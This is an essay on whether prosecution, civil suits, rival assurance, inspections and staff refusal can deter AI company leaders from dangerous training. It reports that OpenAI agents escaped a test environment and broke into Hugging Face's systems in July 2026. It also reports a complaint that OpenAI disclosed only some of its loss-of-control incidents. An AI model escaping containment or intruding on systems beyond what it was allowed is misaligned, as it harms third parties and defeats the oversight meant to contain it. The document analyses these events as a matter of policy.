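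An executive who is out of favour may fear prosecution even if he obeys the law. In September 2025 Trump publicly urged Bondi to act against several opponents, including James Comey, the former FBI director. A grand jury indicted Comey five days later. A judge dismissed the case in November because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, but by then Comey had had to defend himself.

Fear of prosecution deters people from breaking a law only if they are safer when they obey it. The deterrent effect of prison is the amount by which breaking the law raises the leader's chance of punishment, multiplied by how much prison would hurt him. The table uses invented numbers and again counts a 20-year sentence as 1 unit.

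| Leader's situation | Chance of prison if he obeys | Chance if he breaks the law | Deterrent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors follow the evidence | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The president protects him | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The president wants him in prison either way | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| He faces a separate 0.1 risk of an unfair conviction | 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The leader the president wants in prison has five times as much reason to fear it as the one the president protects, but the law does not deter him at all. He might even break it in the hope that a powerful system would protect him. Internment in Northern Ireland had the same weakness. The last row shows that an unfair justice system can still deter, because a risk of unfair conviction weakens the threat only slightly if breaking the law adds a large further risk.

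### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows who might act against a leading AI company when federal prosecutors do not. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment around July 9 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test only on the weekend of July 18 and told Hugging Face on July 20, after Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington the following week, pushing for a quick release of the model involved.

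It is unclear whether any authority has opened a criminal inquiry into the break-in. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The police can investigate without a willing victim, but a case is less attractive when the victim has become the suspect's business partner.

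Prosecutors would also have trouble finding a crime to charge. Cohen and colleagues point to a clause in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, that covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authority and recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company might have been reckless if it told a model to hack, switched off its safeguards and left it a path to the internet. They also cite the 1991 appeals court decision that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers.

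The blogger Seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, objects that the clause requires someone to have intended the break-in itself, and that nobody at OpenAI did. This seems right, since Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* treats the possibility of a crime more seriously but still says the company and its staff have a very good defence.

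A ban on large training runs would avoid this problem, because someone has to decide to start a training run. The response to the break-in is therefore better evidence about who would pursue an AI company than about whether they could convict a leader who knowingly broke a ban.

Politicians in both parties pursued OpenAI. Alabama's Republican attorney general subpoenaed the company in August to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Delaware, which has a Democratic attorney general, also subpoenaed the company (Karl Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). A president's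 friendship would not have stopped any of these inquiries, but none of them threatened an executive with prison.

### State prosecutors

The Constitution lets a president pardon only offences against the United States. In December 2025 Trump announced a pardon for Tina Peters, a former county clerk serving nine years for state crimes in Colorado, but it did not free her. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that a state and the federal government can each prosecute someone for the same act. But California bars a state trial over an act for which a federal court has already convicted or acquitted the defendant, so an executive pardoned after a federal conviction could argue that California can no longer try him.

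The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, wants states to use criminal law against AI companies and the people who run them. He does not expect Trump's Justice Department to act in the public interest. His examples of possible disasters include an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, and one that falsifies drug trial results. He thinks executives would take more care if they could lose their money and spend much of the rest of their lives in prison over such a disaster. He compares them to drunk drivers, who know they are endangering others.

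The comparison also shows a gap in existing law. Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely, but Baker names no statute that makes it a crime to test an AI system without proper safeguards. After a disaster, prosecutors would usually need to prove a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, as Just Security explains. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes to fill this gap by treating an AI's actions and intent as those of the company. Under that rule, OpenAI could be convicted of hacking, but the conviction would not by itself send Altman to prison.

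Baker also assumes that AI executives take these risks for money. A mission-driven leader who is confident that his system is safe will not expect the disaster that would make him a criminal, so the threat of prosecution would hardly affect him. Baker's argument works better as a case for states to forbid dangerous training, which would let prosecutors act before anyone got hurt.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, has said that developers cannot know how people use their products, and that nobody blames Microsoft when a money launderer uses Excel. *Who is Liable If AI Commits a Crime Act* quotes this remark along with industry lobbyists' warnings that strict liability would hold America back in the race with China. The Excel comparison does not fit the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI ran the agents itself, and it would not fit an illegal training run either.

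One state has already begun a criminal investigation of an AI company, though not over Hugging Face. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. According to a Politico report that Currier (2026) reproduces, he said that if ChatGPT were a person, his office would be charging it with murder. The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* says that the investigation also covers Altman. Uthmeier is a Republican, so an AI executive cannot assume that states run by the president's party will leave him alone. But most state attorneys general have to win elections, and some might prosecute an unpopular billionaire on weak evidence. If executives came to expect that, the threat of state prosecution would deter them less.

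The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, and Republican leaders failed to revive the idea in a defence bill that autumn. The Federal Communications Commission also suggested that it could override state laws, and 24 attorneys general opposed this, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

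Proposals to preempt state AI laws often spare "generally applicable" laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* finds little agreement on what the phrase covers, except that such a law does not single out AI. State laws against fraud, hacking and manslaughter would probably survive, while a state ban on large training runs probably would not. States could then still prosecute an executive for crimes that require a victim, but they would lose the law that could stop a dangerous system before the executive used it.

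A state ban would also have limited reach. A laboratory in San Francisco could train its model in a Texas data centre, and its engineers could move there. States normally hand over people charged in another state, but they sometimes refuse if the accused was outside the charging state at the time of the alleged crime. In February 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York refused to extradite a doctor whom Louisiana had charged with prescribing abortion pills to a patient there. The governor of a state that had welcomed an AI laboratory might protect the laboratory's head in the same way.

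### Foreign prosecutors and extradition

A president cannot pardon a crime under foreign law, but he may be able to keep an executive out of a foreign court. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. If Britain banned superintelligence and the United States did not, Britain could not expect to extradite an American for building it. Even if both countries had a ban, the US secretary of state would make the final decision on extradition, and a president who refused to prosecute the executive at home would probably not allow it.

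British law would be hard to apply to a case like the Hugging Face break-in. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the break-in exposed a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer crime law, because it is unclear whether recklessly releasing a system that goes on to hack others should be an offence.

An executive is more exposed to foreign prosecutors when he travels. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024, and a judge barred him from leaving the country for months. In February 2026 French police searched the Paris offices of X, Musk's social network, in a criminal investigation that covered its AI chatbot, Grok, and prosecutors summoned Musk for an interview. The head of an AI laboratory could reduce this risk by staying in America. Someone who thinks he is about to decide humanity's future would hardly consider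 that a serious sacrifice, though someone who enjoys his wealth might. A foreign government could do more to stop him by seizing any chips he keeps in its territory.

### A later administration

If one president declines to prosecute, the next may still do so. In a short post in October 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would create the federal ban, called for prosecutors to charge AI chief executives "when their products break the law" (Sanders, 2026). Someone with this view could run the Justice Department within a few years.

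Prosecutors generally have five years to charge a federal crime, though Congress can set a longer period. If a leader broke a ban in June 2027, prosecutors would have until June 2032, more than three years after Trump leaves office. Hiding the training run would not usually extend the deadline, so prosecutors could not charge the leader if nobody discovered it until 2033. South Korea's legislature reopened the case against its former presidents by changing the time limit, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that legislators cannot revive a prosecution once the limit has passed.

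Suppose the leader is sure this administration won't charge him but sees an even chance that the next one will pursue him as hard as in the original example. The expected loss from prison is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 units, which is enough to deter the profit-motivated executive. If that executive also sees a 0.4 chance that the departing president will pardon him, the expected loss falls to 0.045 units and he breaks the law. Protection also depends on how a case ends. Judge Ho's order prevents any later administration from reviving the charges against Adams, so it protects him from those charges as fully as a pardon would.

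None of this would do much to deter a mission-driven leader who expects his system to have done its work by 2030.

### Civil suits

A pardon does not stop a state from suing. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court over the Hugging Face break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

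OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out his company over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other laboratories have reported similar incidents, which weakens the argument that OpenAI was unusually careless but not the argument that the practice was dangerous.

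California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, they would owe $400,000 together, which OpenAI could easily pay. If it counted one for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to return any profits from the alleged violations, which could seriously threaten a leader who cares about money.

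A mission-driven leader has more reason to worry about the court orders California wants, which would force OpenAI to change its practices. An order that stopped dangerous work would threaten the mission directly. The state has to meet a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial, and a judge can issue a temporary order before the case is over. If executives defied an order, the judge could punish them for contempt, including with jail, and a president could not pardon contempt of a state court.

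These suits are likely to survive federal attempts to override state AI laws, because California is relying on general laws about business and public nuisance. Bonta also has leverage from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The company signed an agreement with him then that included commitments on security and a committee to review the safety of each model, according to a Politico report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

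Civil action can also be slow. California took four months to sue after the break-in, and the case has not yet gone to trial. OpenAI had already announced in August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and several states had demanded answers, so investors and regulators may have influenced the announcement, as well as alarm at what the agents had done.

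## Whether the law can work through rivals and staff instead

OpenAI slowed its work after the Hugging Face break-in, even though no executive faced prison. A criminal ban might also stop a project without frightening its leader. It could convince him that his rivals have stopped, which would remove his reason to race, or it could frighten the people he needs to do the work.

### Racing because someone else will

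Assurance is a leader's confidence that the same rule binds his rivals and that they are keeping it. For assurance to stop a leader who isn't afraid of prison, four things have to be true:

1. He would rather have everyone build AI carefully, and risk coming second, than win a dangerous race.
2. He is racing mainly because he expects a rival to race.
3. The law would stop the rival.
4. He can see that the rival has stopped.

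If all four hold, he has no reason to go on, even if he would have accepted 20 years in prison to beat that rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models teams that can build AI faster by skimping on safety. Each team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, which is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

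Suppose two equally capable laboratories face a temporary ban, and e is 0.5 for both. If both obey, they build their systems later and safely. A laboratory that races has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. It always finishes before one that obeys. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows what one laboratory head can expect.

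| | Rival obeys | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| He obeys | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| He races | 0.70 | 0.525 |

If the rival obeys, the executive does better by obeying too (0.75 versus 0.70), but if the rival races, he does better by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game because his best choice depends on what he expects the rival to do.

However, he will obey only if he is at least 78% sure that his rival will too, because he loses 0.175 if he obeys while the rival races, but only 0.05 if he races while the rival obeys.

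Inspections can lower how sure the executive must be that his rival will obey. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of stopping him in time if he races, after which the rival carries on alone. Racing is then worth 0.64 against a rival who obeys and about 0.47 against one who races, so he obeys if he is at least 53% sure the rival will too. He could be less sure if the rival ran the same risk of getting caught. His own fear of prison plays no part in this calculation, so the sentence matters only if it frightens the rival.

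The original model also shows why a ban should cover every laboratory. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (full). When no team knows how capable anyone is, each chooses μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much the greatest possible skill is worth compared with dropping all precautions. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. Halving e to 0.25 with two teams removes the risk. These results come from algebra, not from observing laboratories, and the model contains no government that could punish anyone.

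Letting rivals see each other's compliance can increase the danger if it also reveals how capable their systems are. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team has a reason to cut corners whenever the second is close behind. Inspectors would ideally tell rivals whether a laboratory is obeying the limit without revealing how good its systems are.

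It can be hard for an AI company to convince rivals of its conclusions about risk, because the supporting evidence might also help them build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, share its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A competitor who doubted the conclusions could not check them.

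### What AI leaders have offered

Several AI leaders have said they would accept limits if their rivals did. In June 2026, OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow AI development, a few days after Anthropic called for an option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

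Amodei (2026) was more specific in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever other companies did. He thought limits on the pace of progress needed coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. He also warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, but a ban could let them all hold it back without such an agreement.

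On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

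Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within a week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures on the measure OpenAI had suggested, which is how well a model predicts text, and said he was eager to collaborate. But he doubted that the measure would work as a limit on its own, because it ignores what models learn in a later stage of training. A laboratory could stay under the limit and put more effort into that stage.

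These statements fit the assurance argument, but they cost very little. A leader who promises to stop if everyone else stops can carry on as long as one rival does. If he sees a 5% chance that all his rivals will accept a binding limit, and stopping would cost him $10 billion, the promise has an expected cost of $500 million, and he gets the public's goodwill immediately.

A limit can also be good for business. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but a company that is behind can also gain from slowing the leader. Executives therefore have reason to support a limit publicly whether or not they are sincere.

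Slowing down while rivals continue is stronger evidence. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But several states were investigating the company by then, so it had other reasons to be careful. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

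The best test would be whether a leader campaigns for a specific bill that would subject his own company to inspectors and penalties. Amodei (2026) partly meets this test in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls for a law that would require audits and embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled but could move when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may be unenthusiastic.

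### Leaders who want to be first

Assurance fails if the leader cares too much about losing. With e at 0.8 instead of 0.5, he would get 0.6 if both laboratories obeyed but still 0.7 if he alone raced, so he would race even if he were certain that the rival had stopped. With these numbers, assurance can work only when e is below 0.6.

A leader may mind losing because he loves money or fame, or because he distrusts his rival's intentions. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship, and knowing that Hassabis was keeping to a safety limit would not have removed that fear. A temporary ban only delays the point at which someone wins.

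Inspections can still deter this leader if his rival obeys. If inspectors stop him, the rival builds the system safely, which is worth 0.2 to the leader. Racing is then worth less to him than obeying once the chance of timely detection is above 20%. The one-in-three threshold for the mission-only leader also assumes that someone else will build the system if he is caught.

Amodei's case shows how a leader can sincerely want careful rivals and still want to be ahead of them. He hopes to get other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. He writes that this strategy works better for the company in the lead, though it also works to some extent from behind. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, but denies that the strategy means rushing to build AI first. Mowshowitz takes him to be admitting that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order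 to race to the top. That is a harsh reading, but the strategy gives Amodei a reason to want the lead even if every rival is careful.

Assuring leaders that their rivals will comply would do less to support a permanent ban than a temporary one. If everyone obeyed a permanent ban, nobody would build superintelligence, and the 0.75 in the table would be replaced by the value the leader places on a world without it. If he values that world below 0.7 because he expects AI to cure most diseases, he will race even though his rivals have stopped. Amodei considers even a pause undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits.

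### Rivals the law does not reach

Amodei also opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. The threat of an American prison sentence gives no assurance that a laboratory in China will hold back. Suppose every American rival obeys, but a leader sees a 30% chance that an equally capable foreign laboratory will race. He is then only 70% sure that nobody else is racing. That is less than the 78% he needs, so he goes ahead unless inspectors are likely to catch him.

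An executive has less reason to race when foreign laboratories are well behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. A lead of 1 equals the head start a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. Keeping advanced chips from foreign laboratories can therefore partly replace assurance by preserving the lead. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls and thinks America's lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If the foreign laboratories keep working, however, the lead provides only extra time.

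Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, wants a worldwide ban on building it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) condemns attacks like the Molotov cocktail thrown at Altman's house and argues that they also cannot work, because AI development would go on without Altman. In his view, the only force that can solve the problem is force used by states under a law that applies to everyone. He says Altman, like everyone else, should be able to predict that force and avoid it by not building superintelligence.

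If a country refused to join, Yudkowsky would rely on diplomacy and, as a last resort, a conventional missile strike on the illegal data centre. He points out that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship. That precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because several countries built the bomb anyway, and on his view of the danger from AI, even one successful violation could be disastrous.

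He is right that assurance depends on predictable enforcement. One reader of the essay objected that states also use force capriciously, and gave prosecutors' discretion as an example. A laboratory head can't count on a rival to obey if the rival has friends who will keep prosecutors away, so political protection for a few laboratories would weaken the law's effect on all the others, including those whose leaders would have been glad to stop.

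The law also needs a clear limit, so that each side can tell whether the other is breaking it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which uses of computing count as making AI more capable, without letting companies evade the definition by relabelling their work. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield preferred a narrower one that exempts safety research and some other work, although every exemption gives a suspicious rival something to dispute. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

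### The people a leader needs

A leader can't carry out a large training run without engineers to run it, finance officers to pay for it, lawyers and directors to approve it, and suppliers of chips and electricity. Most of them are probably less committed than he is. At the original odds, the threat of prison means an expected loss of 0.15 units for each of them. That won't stop a founder who expects to gain a full unit, but it will stop an engineer whose bonus is worth 0.02 units to him.

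In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out when the law should hold gatekeepers liable, meaning people who can prevent an offence by refusing to cooperate. He thought this made sense if practicable penalties could not deter the main offender and the gatekeepers did not have enough reason of their own to refuse. The gatekeepers would also need to be able to detect the offence at a reasonable cost and prevent it reliably, whatever the offender wanted and whoever else he could turn to. A founder who does not fear prison meets the first condition, but his staff might not reliably stop him.

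If a project needs all of 20 people to take part, and the threat of prison gives each an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The threat would stop the project about 88% of the time, even though only two of the 20 would refuse on average. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that the project gets its staff |
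|---|---|
| Each of 20 people has an independent 10% chance of refusing | 12% |
| The laboratory hires believers, who refuse only 2% of the time | 67% |
| The leader can replace each person who refuses, once, with someone just as likely to refuse | 82% |
| There is an even chance that the leader's arguments win everyone over; otherwise each refuses 20% of the time | 51% |
| AI does most of the work, and only five people are needed | 59% |

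People who think advanced AI is a terrible idea seldom apply to the laboratories building it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many were about to sell shares at a high price, so loyalty was not their only motive, and they were not risking prison. Still, their response suggests how hard it might be to find 20 people at a laboratory who would decide independently.

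Arguments can sway a whole staff at once. A leader could tell his engineers that China was about to win, or that the government had secretly approved the work. In the table's fourth row, people still refuse 10% of the time on average, but the project is four times as likely to go ahead as in the first row. Refusals can also spread if a respected scientist walks out and others follow.

The number of people needed to develop AI is falling. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. The threat of prison cannot deter software that takes over work from staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research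 is done by AI itself, which would also help show how much power human staff still have to stop a project.

Staff who refuse still know what the leader is planning after he replaces them, and they can report it. If half of them do, each of the original 20 has a 5% chance of refusing and reporting, so the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Staff may therefore be more useful to the law as witnesses than as workers the leader can't replace. Protecting and rewarding those who report violations would make a ban much more effective, provided the authorities acted before the training run was finished.

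Evidence on how employees behave when they risk prosecution is not very encouraging. In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, Feng and colleagues (2011) compared finance chiefs at American companies that had manipulated their accounts with those at similar companies that had not. The finance chiefs involved in manipulation faced heavy penalties when regulators caught them, yet they had stood to gain no more from a higher share price than the others. Their chief executives had more to gain and more power than those at the other companies. The researchers concluded that the finance chiefs had given in to pressure from their chief executives.

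Engineers can give in too. At Volkswagen, they developed software that cheated on American emissions tests, and the company sold cars with it for years before regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. One of the engineers, James Liang, was later sentenced to 40 months in prison. As with the famous executives, though, the public rarely hears about the people who refused.

AI employees might refuse more often than these examples suggest. They can usually find another well-paid job, and more than a thousand of them have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But the signatories asked governments for help and did not promise to stop working. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that the world is in a deadly race in which no actor is willing to stop alone. A ban that also bound other laboratories could make it easier for staff like him to refuse, so assurance may matter to employees as well as to their leaders.

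Suppliers look like better gatekeepers, since laboratories do not choose an electricity company for its beliefs about the future. But suppliers may still depend on a laboratory's money. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all supply computing to AI laboratories in which they own stakes. Harsh penalties could also make suppliers so cautious that they turn away universities and small companies whose work is legal.

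### Cutting off chips and power

A threat of prison works only if it changes somebody's mind, whereas cutting off chips or electricity stops a training run whatever the leader and his staff want. This approach, called incapacitation, doesn't require a trial, although a president could still protect a laboratory by telling officials not to cut the power.

The law can also use inspections to give a laboratory head better assurance about his rivals. He cannot know how much a rival fears prison, but he may believe inspectors who have counted and disconnected the rival's chips. Inspections would help most with foreign laboratories, where an American threat of prison means little, if their governments allowed them.

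Laboratories use the same kinds of chips for legal work as they would use for illegal work. Disconnecting a company's data centres would therefore also cut off its customers and its safety researchers. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Anthropic has proposed measuring how a laboratory divides its computing among different purposes, but a company that wanted to cheat would have a reason to misreport this.

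Physical control still needs criminal law to stop people from smuggling chips. Smugglers are mostly after money, which should make them easier to deter than a founder with a mission, but the record is mixed. Wilfully breaking American export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders and Casar bill. Yet in December 2025 the Justice Department announced that one smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. An advanced training run needs equipment worth billions of dollars, so a leader who relied on smugglers would need many networks of that size, and any of them could lead the police to him.
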